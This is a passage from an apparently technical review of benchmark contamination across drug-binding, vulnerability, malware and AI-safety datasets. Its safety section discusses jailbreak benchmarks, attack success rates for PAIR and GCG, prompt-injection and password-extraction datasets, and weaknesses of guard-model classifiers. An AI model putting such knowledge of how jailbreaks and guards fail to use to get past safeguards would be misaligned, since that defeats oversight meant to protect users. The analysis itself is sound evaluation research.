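With the original training data, Pafnucy was the best model tested on the full set. After the correction, its typical error grew from a factor of about 11 to about 30, and it fell behind GenScore, a newer model with an error of 1.362. The model in the last row does fairly well without any information about the protein. Because how well a ligand fits depends on the protein, this model must be using something else, such as its memory of similar ligands.

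The test complexes with relatives in PDBbind are slightly easier in themselves, but most of GEMS's advantage on them disappeared when those relatives were removed from the training data. When trained on the original data, GEMS had an error of 1.483 on the 144 test complexes without a relative. Its published overall error implies an error of about 0.88 on the other 141. When trained on CleanSplit, GEMS had errors of 1.367 and about 1.24 on the same two groups.

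Removing relatives and repetition at the same time could also have obscured the effect of each. Graber and colleagues tested the two steps separately and found that removing the relatives worsened test scores, while removing repetition improved them. The combined result therefore slightly understates how much the relatives had contributed.

However, the filter removes a training complex that is similar to a test complex only if their binding strengths are also close. It keeps those with very different binding strengths because they are informative for chemists. A model that relies on similar examples therefore loses the helpful ones and is left with the misleading ones, so its score may fall further than it would with entirely unrelated training data.

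Other work on PDBbind supports the main finding. *Leak Proof PDBBind* (2023) kept similar complexes on the same side of its data split, and the retrained models did better than the originals on a completely separate test set. *HonestAffinity* (2026) reports that correlations for several published models drop by 0.10 to 0.20 on this version. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) reports that graphDelta, a method from 2020, came second when trained on CleanSplit. This looks like a misunderstanding, because Graber and colleagues managed to retrain only two published models, Pafnucy and GenScore, and took the other models' scores from the literature.

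### Merged datasets of software vulnerabilities

A vulnerability detector is a model that predicts whether a piece of code contains a security flaw. Its training data usually come from public records of security fixes, and the code before each fix serves as the vulnerable example. Several datasets collect these fixes, so they contain many of the same functions (self-contained blocks of code).

PrimeVul combines code from several older datasets, including BigVul, CrossVul, CVEfixes and DiverseVul, according to *Learning to Focus* (2025). In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding and colleagues (2024) explain that they removed formatting differences, hashed every function and kept only one copy of each. This ensures that no vulnerable function appears in both the training and test sets, although a copy with renamed variables could still do so. They excluded Devign, another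 well-known dataset, because many of its code changes were unrelated to security.

A 7-billion-parameter model's F1 score fell from 68.26% on BigVul to 3.09% on PrimeVul. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged functions that are really vulnerable) and recall (the share of vulnerable functions that the model flags).

Duplicates may not account for the whole fall, because PrimeVul differs from BigVul in other ways. Ding and colleagues also corrected the labels. Older datasets often label every function changed in a security fix as vulnerable, even if the programmer only tidied it up. PrimeVul's test functions are also newer than its training functions, and a detector may do worse on newer code regardless of duplication.

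Class balance affects F1 too. PrimeVul has 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 harmless ones, so 3% are vulnerable. Suppose a detector finds 60% of vulnerable functions and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. Its F1 is 67% if 10% of the functions are vulnerable, but 53% if 3% are, although the detector hasn't changed. So imbalance can lower F1 noticeably, but it can hardly explain a fall from 68% to 3%.

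A subset of PrimeVul avoids the imbalance by pairing each vulnerable function with its repaired version. This makes the test much harder, because the two versions share at least 80% of their code. In the strictest tests by Ding and colleagues, even GPT-4, a model from 2023, did about as well as random guessing. The pairs have since become a common test for newer detectors. *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (2026) first reproduces detectors on their original datasets, then compares them all on the PrimeVul pairs. This is a fairer way to compare detectors, but any drop in score from the original dataset to the pairs would again have several causes.

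*Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) isolates the effect of copies on accuracy in a related task, classifying images made from malicious programs. The researchers kept only one image from each group of near-duplicates in six benchmarks and retrained the models. Accuracy fell by 5.3 to 10.5 points on the four benchmarks with many copies shared between the training and test sets, and didn't change measurably on the other two.

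Removing duplicates had also made the training sets smaller, which could have caused the fall in accuracy. To check, the researchers fixed a test set, removed all images related to it from the training data and varied the rest. Accuracy depended on the number of distinct training images, and adding duplicates of them didn't raise it towards its earlier level. The fall must therefore have come from test images with a copy in the training data. A similar experiment on BigVul, with the labels and class balance held fixed, would show how much duplicates had contributed to its high scores.

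### Which corrections changed a ranking

PDBbind is the only benchmark where correcting for relatives in the training data clearly changed the order of models, with Pafnucy falling behind GenScore. On CIFAR-100, the order of the six models stayed the same. On CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 and DenseNet-BC swapped places, but they had been only 0.01 points apart. In the drug-discovery audit, the leading model changed mainly because of conflicting labels. The headline result for PrimeVul is the collapse of one model's score, which doesn't show whether the order of detectors changed. There are no corrected scores for the COVID-19 models or the mixed-up MATH splits, so a new ranking isn't possible.

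Rankings on CIFAR were stable because the correction affected all the models similarly. Their error rates rose by 8% to 12% of the original value on CIFAR-10 and by 12% to 14% on CIFAR-100. Pafnucy's error rose by 42%, while GenScore's rose much less. Both models had trained on the same complexes and could exploit the same relatives, but Pafnucy apparently relied on them more. Training every model on the same data therefore does not guarantee a fair ranking.

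## Shared ancestry in safety evaluation

Most safety evaluations of language models measure either whether a model refuses harmful requests or how well a guard model, a type of classifier, distinguishes harmful prompts or responses from harmless ones. The harmful requests include jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. Either kind of system can score well because it was trained on examples related to those in the test. For example, a chatbot trained to refuse the requests in an old benchmark may look safe on a new benchmark that reuses them, but still answer an unfamiliar request for the same information.

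Reuse of safety data has grown quickly. In the review by Röttger and colleagues, 34 of the 59 datasets published in 2024 (57.6%) drew on older ones, compared with 10 of 43 (23.3%) in 2023. Ten of the 34 took all their items from older datasets, and the other 24 took some. These figures count a dataset the same way whether it reuses one prompt or a thousand.

The counts also can't include unknown reuse, such as older prompts that a language model repeated from memory. Twenty-one of the 102 datasets published in 2023 and 2024 were written entirely by language models, most often some version of GPT-3.5.

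### AdvBench and its relatives

AdvBench, released in 2023, contains 520 harmful requests written by a language model. Three well-known benchmarks from 2024 are related to it:

| Benchmark | Items | Items linked to older datasets | Other items |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 510 | 200 modelled on existing datasets, including AdvBench and TDC 2023 | 310 |
| JailbreakBench | 100 | 18 from AdvBench, 27 from TDC 2023 or HarmBench | 55 |
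| StrongREJECT | 313 | 25 from AdvBench, 67 from six other sources | 221 |

The dataset from the TDC 2023 competition later became part of HarmBench. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu et al., 2024) gives AdvBench's share of StrongREJECT as 10% in the main text, but the exact count in the appendix is 25 of 313, or 8%.

The link between AdvBench and HarmBench is the least clear. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) write in *HarmBench* that they modelled 200 of their requests on existing datasets. HarmBench would descend from AdvBench if they reworded its requests, but not if they only wrote new ones of the same kind. Finding out requires comparing the items in the two benchmarks.

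Shared ancestry matters because Mazeika and colleagues prohibit HarmBench users from tuning attacks or defences on the test items, or on requests "semantically identical" to them. A team that has trained a model to refuse everything in AdvBench can't know whether it has broken this rule until it compares AdvBench with HarmBench.

The overlap between JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT is also uncertain, and through AdvBench alone they could share anywhere from 0 to 18 items. If both teams had drawn at random from AdvBench, the expected number of shared items would be 18 × 25 / 520 ≈ 0.9. But both were looking for clear and distinct requests, so they may well have picked some of the same ones.

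Borrowed items can also carry over flaws from the original dataset. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of AdvBench's 520 prompts ask for essentially the same dangerous instructions. A model that reliably refuses this one request passes 4.6% of the benchmark, and a random subset of 50 prompts would contain about two versions of it. Mazeika and colleagues ran a small check in which one of them tried to find the requested information with Google, spending 10 minutes on 20 requests from each dataset. The search succeeded for half of the AdvBench requests, so complying with many of them gives a user little extra help. It never succeeded for the HarmBench requests that come with an accompanying text.

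Souly and colleagues tried to filter out such flaws. They compared the embeddings of candidate prompts to remove near-duplicates, and rejected vague or unanswerable prompts by hand. They also dropped any prompt that at least one of nine well-known models readily answered. This last filter makes StrongREJECT better for testing jailbreaks, because a successful attack must have overcome a refusal. It also ensures that those nine models refuse nearly all the prompts in their original form, so a high refusal rate without an attack is weak evidence of their safety. The 25 prompts from AdvBench are among those that models refuse most reliably.

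### Counting relatives as separate tests

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a paper on aligning models from the start of training, shows how these relatives can end up side by side. Its evaluation suite includes the following:

- all 520 AdvBench prompts;
- all 313 StrongREJECT prompts;
- rewritten versions of 50 AdvBench prompts;
- 1,600 prompts made by combining each of JailbreakBench's 100 requests with 16 different additions;
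- a test that makes 12 attempts at each of the same 100 requests.

AdvBench, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench together contain at most 890 different requests (520 + 288 + 82). This count excludes the 25 StrongREJECT requests and 18 JailbreakBench requests that are already in AdvBench. The rewritten and combined prompts add no new requests.

Using the same requests in several tests is a sensible way to compare attacks. If one attack succeeds more often than another on the same 100 requests, the choice of requests can't explain the difference. The suite also applies the same judge across benchmarks, which removes another source of variation. But because the tests share requests, good results on all five are not five separate pieces of evidence that a model refuses harmful requests in general.

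The 1,600 prompts also give less precision than 1,600 independent prompts would. If they were independent and half the attacks succeeded, the standard error of the success rate would be √(0.25/1,600) = 1.25 percentage points. If all 16 versions of a request always succeeded or failed together, there would be only 100 independent observations, and the standard error would be 5 points. The true figure is between the two.

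Comparing refusal rates between benchmarks is harder still. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviews 13 collections of prompts that ask for malicious code, including AdvBench and JailbreakBench. The collections range from 100 to 12,662 prompts and were written and labelled in different ways, so the same refusal rate can mean different things. Young and Moody also tested 13 coding models in unpublished work. The models almost always refused to explain a harmful topic, but complied much more often when asked to write the corresponding program. The gap between the two refusal rates ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points, depending on the model. A benchmark that inherits mostly requests for explanations will therefore make such a model look safer than one that inherits requests for code.

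Young and Moody also point out that anyone merging these collections has to work out from scratch how the prompts in each one were chosen. A source field for every item would solve part of this problem.

### JailbreakBench's results by source

JailbreakBench has such a field, and its creators used it. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, report separate attack success rates for the new requests and for those from each older source. The success rate is the percentage of requests for which an attack gets the model to comply. These are some of the results for three published attacks on models from 2023 and early 2024:

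| Attack | Model | 55 new | 18 from AdvBench | 27 from TDC/HarmBench | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Vicuna | 58 | 83 | 81 | 69 |
| PAIR | GPT-3.5 | 65 | 89 | 70 | 71 |
| PAIR | GPT-4 | 31 | 28 | 44 | 34 |
| GCG | Vicuna | 80 | 83 | 78 | 80 |
| GCG | GPT-3.5 | 47 | 50 | 44 | 47 |
| Prompt with RS | Vicuna | 82 | 100 | 96 | 89 |
| Prompt with RS | Llama 2 | 85 | 100 | 93 | 90 |
| Prompt with RS | GPT-4 | 73 | 89 | 81 | 78 |

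Identifying which requests are borrowed is good reporting because it lets readers who already know how PAIR performs on AdvBench look only at the new requests, where PAIR succeeds against Vicuna 58% of the time instead of 69%.

The results also allow a rough check for contamination. If developers had trained the models to refuse the older, better-known requests, attacks should succeed less often on those. In most rows, they succeeded more often. PAIR succeeded against Vicuna on 37 of the 45 borrowed requests and 32 of the 55 new ones, a difference of 24 points, or about 2.7 standard errors.

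Chao and colleagues think the mix of subjects explains this pattern. They wanted ten requests in each of ten categories, and older datasets have plenty of requests about malware but few about, for example, government decisions. The new requests had to fill such gaps, so their subjects differ from those of the older ones. Another possible reason is that attack developers tune their methods on older requests. If so, the pattern should be clearest for GCG, which came out in the same paper as AdvBench, but GCG's success rates hardly depend on the source of the requests.

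That seems plausible, but the data can't confirm it. Separating the effect of source from that of subject would require comparing sources within each category, and each category has only ten requests. Even in the full table, a single AdvBench request accounts for 5.6 percentage points.

### Relatives among the graders

Safety benchmarks often use a language model to judge whether a response is harmful, and the data used to choose that judge can come from older datasets. To choose JailbreakBench's judge, Chao and colleagues took requests from AdvBench, attacked several models with them and collected 200 prompts and responses. They added 100 harmless examples from XSTest, a test for excessive refusals. Three experts labelled all the examples, and the researchers picked Llama-3-70B, which agreed with the experts' majority 90.7% of the time.

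The judge performed well when tested on requests from AdvBench, which supplies only 18 of the 100 requests in the benchmark. The judge's accuracy on the other 82 could be lower, especially in categories that are rare in AdvBench.

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned StrongREJECT's smaller judge on 14,896 responses, of which 10,837 (73%) were responses to HarmBench prompts. They kept the training and validation prompts separate, and excluded the StrongREJECT prompts that they used to compare the judge with human ratings. The design is sound, and the judge agreed well with the human ratings. But a researcher who checks the judge on responses to HarmBench prompts may be testing it on its own training data. A lineage graph that only records where the questions came from would not show this link.

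### Leaving out whole datasets

Developers usually train guard models and similar classifiers on a combination of many public datasets, and often test them on held-out items from the same datasets. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested how much this inflates their scores.

Fomin combined 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include AdvBench, HarmBench, several collections of jailbreaks, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in emails or other material that an AI agent reads. The harmless prompts come from sources such as company emails and ordinary instructions. Fomin ran each prompt through a language model, recorded the model's internal activations, and trained a simple classifier on those activations rather than on the text.

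There were two main ways of testing:

1. In five-fold cross-validation, the program divides all the prompts into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, then repeats this for every part. The training and test prompts come from the same datasets.
2. In a leave-one-dataset-out test, the program trains on all the datasets except one and tests on the one it left out, then repeats this for every dataset.

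For the second test, Fomin treated two of the datasets, Mosscap and Gandalf, as one because both consist of attempts to extract a password under the same system prompt. Leaving out only one would have kept a closely related dataset in the training data.

The main measure is AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen malicious prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

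| Language model | Cross-validation | Leave-one-dataset-out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

For Llama, the classifier puts 0.4% of such pairs in the wrong order in cross-validation and 8.8% when it hasn't seen the dataset. The drop in accuracy varies a lot between datasets. When Fomin left out the whole dataset, accuracy on the mixed dataset jayavibhav fell from 94.5% on its official test split to 69.1%, but accuracy on safeguard, another mixed dataset, only fell from 97.9% to 96.7%. The two figures for each dataset come from different samples, so small differences between them don't mean much.

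Part of the drop in AUC may be an artefact of how Fomin calculated it. The leave-one-dataset-out figure pools scores from 17 classifiers, one for each dataset left out. If one classifier tends to give higher scores than another, the pooled AUC falls even if both separate malicious from harmless prompts well. Fomin reports that the best cut-off varied widely between these classifiers. Unpredictable scores on unfamiliar data are still a problem for a company that has to choose one cut-off in advance.

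### What the classifier learned instead

The classifier may have learned to recognize datasets. Six of the 17 contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so for those 11 the source determines the label, as it did with some of the COVID-19 scans. Fomin trained a second classifier to identify a prompt's source. It was right 89.1% of the time using the raw activations and 96.6% of the time using features that another program had extracted from them.

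Accuracy still fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets with a more even mix of malicious and harmless prompts, so single-label datasets don't fully explain the drop.

To find out which features depend on particular datasets, Fomin compared the weight *w* that the classifier gives a feature when it trains on everything with the weight *w₋ᵢ* it gives the same feature when dataset *i* is missing:

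retention = minimum over all *i* of (*w₋ᵢ* / *w*)

A retention near 1 means the feature is useful whichever dataset is missing. If a feature's weight falls from 0.8 to 0.02 without one dataset, its retention is 0.025, and the feature probably indicated that dataset rather than malice. For Llama, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features (28%) had a retention below 0.5. This share depends strongly on the cut-off, ranging from 14% at 0.3 to 56% at 0.7.

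Removing those 14 features changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carry the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the 14 features cause the drop. Seven standard remedies also failed, including reweighting the datasets and training the classifier to ignore where a prompt came from. The best of them improved accuracy by 0.7 points.

In one failed attempt, Fomin removed the 16 directions in the activations that best distinguish the datasets, and accuracy on unseen datasets fell by 1.75 points. Removing 16 random directions made practically no difference. Information about a prompt's source therefore seems to overlap partly with information about whether it is malicious, which would make it hard to remove one and keep the other.

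### Related datasets without copied prompts

Fomin also left out whole categories of datasets. This table gives the accuracy for Llama when only the tested dataset is missing from the training data and when its whole category is missing:

| Category | One dataset missing | Whole category missing |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (AdvBench and HarmBench) | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
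| Prompt injections in external material | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

The harmful requests stand out because the classifier can still learn from HarmBench when AdvBench is missing, or vice versa, but recognizes fewer than half of the requests when both are missing. Fomin's results for the separate datasets imply an average of about 70% rather than 71.1%, so the two sets of figures may come from slightly different runs. The discrepancy hardly affects the size of the drop.

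The combined figure of 44.6% also doesn't show the large difference between the two datasets. With only the tested dataset missing, the classifier recognized 90.8% of AdvBench's requests and 42.8% of HarmBench's. If the combined figure is weighted by the number of prompts, it corresponds to about 410 of the 920 requests. Even if all 410 were from AdvBench, accuracy on AdvBench would be 79%, so removing HarmBench as well must have lowered accuracy on AdvBench by at least 12 points.

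Copied prompts don't seem to be responsible. Fomin searched for duplicates across the datasets and found that 10.5% of prompts had one, all harmless, such as common instructions and email headers. The model's activations for AdvBench and HarmBench are still unusually similar, as one would expect if Mazeika and colleagues wrote new requests in the style of older ones. So training a classifier on one dataset can help it classify items from another just because the two are similar in style and subject.

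The drop could also come from having too few plain harmful requests in the training data. AdvBench and HarmBench are the only two datasets in the collection that consist of such requests, so leaving out both removes most examples of them as well as a related dataset. The classifier might have done equally badly if the two datasets had been unrelated. The small drop for jailbreaks doesn't rule this out, because at least two mixed datasets containing jailbreaks stayed in the training data. A better test would replace HarmBench with an equally large set of harmful requests written by people who had never seen AdvBench.

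Mazeika and colleagues observed something similar with attacks. They trained a model to resist GCG, and it resisted GCG and its variants better than any other model they tested. It improved less against attacks that work differently. They suggest training against several different attacks.

Leaving out one dataset does not eliminate all the leakage from duplicate harmless prompts, although Fomin writes that it does. A prompt that occurs in two datasets stays in the training data when only one of them is left out. Removing these duplicates would probably lower the leave-one-dataset-out results further, as Fomin also expects. The general remedy is to keep all related items on the same side of the split.

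The comparison with existing guard models isn't entirely fair either. Llama Guard detected 97.4% of the harmful requests, while Fomin's classifier detected 69.7% when the tested dataset was left out of its training data. Fomin could not exclude AdvBench, HarmBench or related datasets from Llama Guard's training data in the same way, so Llama Guard's score may benefit from familiarity with them.

### Guard models on public and new prompts

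Another way to check whether a model is familiar with benchmark prompts is to test it on new ones. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on prompts from public datasets and on 145 new prompts. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but got only 33.8% of the new ones right. Young suggests that the model may have overfitted to public benchmarks or been trained on some of them.

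The description of the test set contains a mistake. Young gives a total of 1,445 prompts, but the sources in the paper's table add up to 1,545:

| Source | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts | 135 | 10 |
| JailbreakBench | 100 | 100 |
| TrustAIRLab (jailbreaks from the web) | 500 | 0 |
| jackhhao (jailbreaks) | 200 | 0 |
| OpenAssistant (ordinary conversations) | 0 | 500 |
| Sum | 935 | 610 |

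The table's bottom row gives 510 harmless prompts instead of 610, most likely because Young didn't use the 100 harmless prompts from JailbreakBench. The published accuracies fit this explanation. Qwen3Guard got 82.0% of the harmful prompts and 91.2% of the harmless ones right, which gives the reported overall accuracy of 85.3% if there were 935 harmful and 510 harmless prompts.

A more serious problem with comparing 91.0% and 33.8% is that the two sets have different proportions of harmful prompts. By these counts, the public set has 800 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, whereas almost all the new prompts are harmful. A guard model that lets nearly everything through would get the 500 harmless prompts right, so it would score higher on the public set than on the new one even if neither set overlapped with its training data.

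The published figures are enough to correct for this. Qwen3Guard flagged 82.0% of all 935 harmful prompts, or about 767. It got 33.8% of the 145 new prompts right, or 49. At most ten of those 49 were harmless, so it flagged between 39 and 49 of the 135 new harmful prompts, which is 29% to 36%. That leaves 718 to 728 of the 800 public harmful prompts, or 90% to 91%. The same calculation for five other models gives:

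| Guard model | Public, all prompts | New, all prompts | Public, harmful only | New, harmful only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–45% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
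| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The gap remains large for the three best models, but the reported 26-point gap for LlamaGuard-3-8B disappears. That model flagged about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both the public and the new sets, and its higher public score came from the harmless conversations.

### Contamination or harder prompts?

The remaining gap for Qwen3Guard could mean that it was trained on some of the public prompts, or that the new ones are harder. Young wrote the new prompts to look like legitimate requests from researchers or businesses, whereas many of the public ones are openly harmful. Across all ten models, the error rate was 96.8% on the 28 new prompts with a business setting, but ranged from 8.9% to 27.8% across JailbreakBench's categories. A guard model that had never seen any of these prompts might well catch 90% of the openly harmful requests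 but only 35% of the disguised ones.

It is also debatable whether a guard model should block all the new prompts, since some of Young's examples are questions that an honest employee might ask. The annotators agreed closely on the labels (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), but this doesn't prove that blocking such questions is right. When Mazeika and colleagues built HarmBench, they tried to remove or change requests that people might well make for harmless reasons. A test that keeps such requests will be harder for any guard model designed to avoid annoying ordinary users.

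The public prompts also differ in difficulty, and publication alone doesn't seem to make a prompt easy. The TrustAIRLab jailbreaks date from 2022 and 2023, and the ten models together still got 56.9% of them wrong.

Young acknowledges that the experiment can't prove contamination, and that writing the new prompts personally may have favoured attacks that seemed likely to succeed. The small number of new prompts matters less, because the margin of error, about 8 points, is far smaller than Qwen3Guard's gap. The experiment lacks a counterpart to TruthfulQA's retro-holdout, which would be a set of new, openly harmful prompts as easy as the public ones.

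Young recommends choosing guard models by how well they generalize rather than by overall accuracy, and names Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, which had the smallest gap between accuracy on old and new prompts, as a possible choice against new attacks. But a model can also have a small gap because it is equally unreliable on both. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B flagged about half of the harmful prompts in each set and got only 65.7% of the harmless ones right. Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B had a gap of 38 points, but it caught nearly as many of the new harmful prompts and got 88.0% of the harmless ones right. It would be the better choice for most users, because accuracy on new prompts matters more than the size of the gap.

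## Removing duplicates, splitting by ancestor and counting related benchmarks

Two datasets are independent at a given level if no item in one is linked to an item in the other at that level. Two non-overlapping halves of Archive S are independent at the level of copies and rewordings, but not at the level of sources. Anyone who claims that two datasets are independent therefore has to say which kind of link they ruled out.

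A test set should be independent of the training data for the test to be fair. T contains the originals of about 80 of B's questions, so B is not a fair test for a model trained on T. Benchmarks should also be independent of each other when their results are weighed together. A and B share 200 questions, so a model that gets lucky on those will score higher on both, even if it trained on neither.

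*Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), an audit of a well-known archive of time-series datasets, treats duplicates and shared sources as separate problems. It hashes every series to find copies, then checks whether the same person, device or recording session supplied data to both sides of the split. It labels each split "leaking", "clean" or "unknown". The "unknown" label is useful because the lack of a known link is weak evidence that no link exists.

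### Cleaning and splitting a family of datasets

Suppose a team wants to build new training and test sets from S, A, B and T, for a model that has already trained on T. It could proceed as follows:

1. Pool all the entries, 2,400 in this case, and record where each one came from.
2. Work out which version of each dataset is in the pool.
3. Match the items, from exact copies to rewordings. The 2,400 entries contain only 1,300 different questions, the 1,000 in S and the 300 that B's makers wrote.
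4. Keep one copy of each question, with a list of the others.
5. Set aside the 400 questions in T, and any close relatives. They can go into the training set but not into the test, which leaves at most 900 candidates for the test.
6. Sort the remaining questions into groups of relatives, and assign each whole group to one side.

The second step matters because the same name can refer to several datasets. *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026) describes MMLU-Redux as 3,000 questions from 30 of MMLU's 57 subjects, while *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) describes it as 5,399 questions from all 57.

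For the fourth step, *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of photographs of discarded data-centre hardware, prioritises originals over artificially altered copies and larger images over smaller ones. For questions, a sensible rule is to keep the earliest wording and the latest corrected answer. If two copies have different answers and neither is a known correction, a person should look at them.

The fifth step has to come before the split. If the team first drew 260 of the 1,300 questions at random as its test set, about 80 would come from T. Deleting them afterwards would leave a smaller test set with a different mix of questions.

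The groups in the last step contain items that are related but not duplicates, such as two problems that differ only in their numbers. Lavertu, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *Refnd*, explain the reasoning with peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. Peptides from one evolutionary family look alike and tend to have similar properties, so a model can recognize the family and predict its average without learning anything more general. To prevent this, no family in the test set can appear in the training set. Lavertu and colleagues link any two items that are similar enough, and treat all items connected by a chain of links as one group.

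Ignoring groups can cause a lot of leakage. In *E-Waste-Bench*, a random split leaves 75% of test images with a relative in the training set. The grouped split leaves none, but that is true by definition, because only images in the same group count as relatives. A group consists of a central image and others whose 64-bit fingerprints differ from its own in at most 6 bits. Two nearly identical images can therefore fall on opposite sides of the split if one differs from the centre in 6 bits and the other in 7.

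If the groups are unknown, one can still compare the training and test sets directly. *PhreshPhish* (2025), a dataset of phishing websites, does this because many sites come from the same phishing kit and there is usually no record of which one. It drops every test site that is too similar to a training site. This is simpler than grouping, but it catches only related sites that look alike.

### How one group can swallow the collection

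Linking every pair of items that are related in any way can make the groups useless, even though it seems safest. If the team also linked all questions from the same source, the 1,000 questions from S would form a single group with 77% of the pool.

Combining different kinds of link makes this worse. Suppose two exam papers have 50 questions each, and one question appears in both. Linking only copies connects just that pair, and linking only questions from the same paper produces two groups of 50. Using both kinds of link puts all the questions in one group, and a single copied question is enough to add a whole third paper to it.

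Zheng and Xu (2026), in *A Symmetric Layer-Union Audit of Component Collapse in Hierarchical Procedural Corpora*, measured this effect in six collections of instructions and similar texts. The table shows the share of all passages in the largest group:

| Collection | Linked by similar text | Linked by document | Linked by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doc2Dial (government services) | 1.3% | 1.6% | 98.8% |
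| MyFixit (repair guides) | 0.2% | 0.1% | 41.6% |
| Human Know-How | 0.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| OpenPI | 1.9% | 0.1% | 10.6% |
| X-WLP | 0.5% | 0.9% | 10.4% |
| WIQA | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.5% |

We can't tell from these results how common the problem is, because Zheng and Xu knew about MyFixit when they chose the collections. WIQA barely changed, since it has very few links between similar passages.

A large group doesn't always prevent a split, because it can go into the training set. In MyFixit, that would leave 58% of the passages for testing. In Doc2Dial, it would leave only about 380 of 31,602, and these would be unusual because almost all the other passages are connected.

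Mathematics training data would probably present the same difficulty. ATLAS traced 1.45 million problems to 20 atomic sources, two of which account for 44% of the problems. Linking problems by source would leave about 20 groups at most, and any problem that appears in two sources would merge their groups.

### Three ways to break up a giant group

One remedy is to drop the weaker kind of link. *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (2026) uses 1,833 examples of moving from Oracle databases to PostgreSQL. Grouping them by both PostgreSQL target and documentation family put 96% in one group. Grouping by target alone produced 664 groups, the largest containing 2.8% of the examples. Splitting the data this way reduced the share of test examples that had a target in common with examples outside the test set from 72% in the original split to zero. However, 88 of the 113 documentation families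 in the new test set also occur in training, so many of the topics are still familiar.

Lavertu and colleagues cut links more selectively. Their program divides large groups into densely connected communities, assigns whole communities to training or test, and then deletes any training item that still has a link to a test item. They tried it on 11,059 peptides, predicting how strongly each one inhibits bacteria. These are the average correlations between predicted and measured values:

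| Split | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.599 | 0.664 |
| Clusters from a standard tool, MMseqs2 | 0.553 | 0.575 |
| Communities, with linked training items deleted | 0.516 | 0.505 |

The neural network's advantage disappeared, so it had probably relied more on relatives than the linear model had. The researchers gave all three splits training sets of the same size, so the loss of data can't explain the lower scores. The reported sizes of the final training, validation and test sets add up to about 8,870, which means roughly a fifth of the peptides were lost.

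A stricter split can make a test less realistic. If a laboratory mostly studies variants of known peptides, for example, the test should include such variants. Lavertu and colleagues recommend setting the similarity threshold so that test items differ from the training data about as much as the items the model will be used on.

The second remedy is to split by atomic source and ignore links between sources. This keeps every item and is easy to explain. But sources also differ in subject and difficulty, so a drop in score has several possible causes, as with the prompt classifiers that did worse on datasets left out of their training. Sources may also overlap. *bioLeak* (2026), which presents software for finding leakage in biomedical data, reports near-identical samples in different studies, some probably from the same patient. Leaving out a whole study therefore doesn't guarantee independence,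 and one still has to look for copies across sources.

The third remedy is to collect new test items. This leaves the training data intact and can remove the link to the old source. It usually costs the most, and the ImageNet retest shows how hard it is to match the difficulty of an old test.

Grouping by close relatives seems the best default for most benchmark families because it removes the links most likely to reveal an answer without losing much data. A test on a new source can then check whether the result holds more widely.

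### What the clean-up costs

Deleting test items makes new scores incomparable with old ones. In *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets*, Gupta, Ross and colleagues (2024) removed easy, apparently leaked and very similar questions from three benchmarks. MMLU's test set shrank from 14,042 to 8,000 questions, and the best model's score fell from 84.1% to 74.3%, but the ranking of the 11 models tested did not change. These results are weak evidence about the effect of removing duplicates, because the researchers classed 35% of MMLU's questions as easy and only 3.3% as similar.

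One way to keep old scores usable is to delete relatives of the test items from the training data and leave the test set unchanged, as in the cleaned version of PDBbind. This works only for models that someone can retrain. Another way is to include the old tests whole in the new one. *Building a Dataset for Music Sample Identification* (2026) describes data for recognizing which older recording a track has sampled. With a random split of the known links, 54% of the test recordings also appeared in the training or validation data. The makers instead split by group and put all 184 groups connected to two older benchmarks into the test set. They warn that their method can wrongly separate related recordings, which would leave hidden leakage.

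Deleting duplicates can also change a benchmark's mix of topics. Suppose 100 of a benchmark's 500 questions are about geometry, and a model answers 50% of those and 80% of the others correctly, so it scores 74%. If 60 of the geometry questions and 40 of the others have copies in the training data, deleting them cuts geometry's share from 20% to 10%. At the same accuracy on each topic, the model now scores 77%. Weighting the topics by their original shares brings the score back to 74%.

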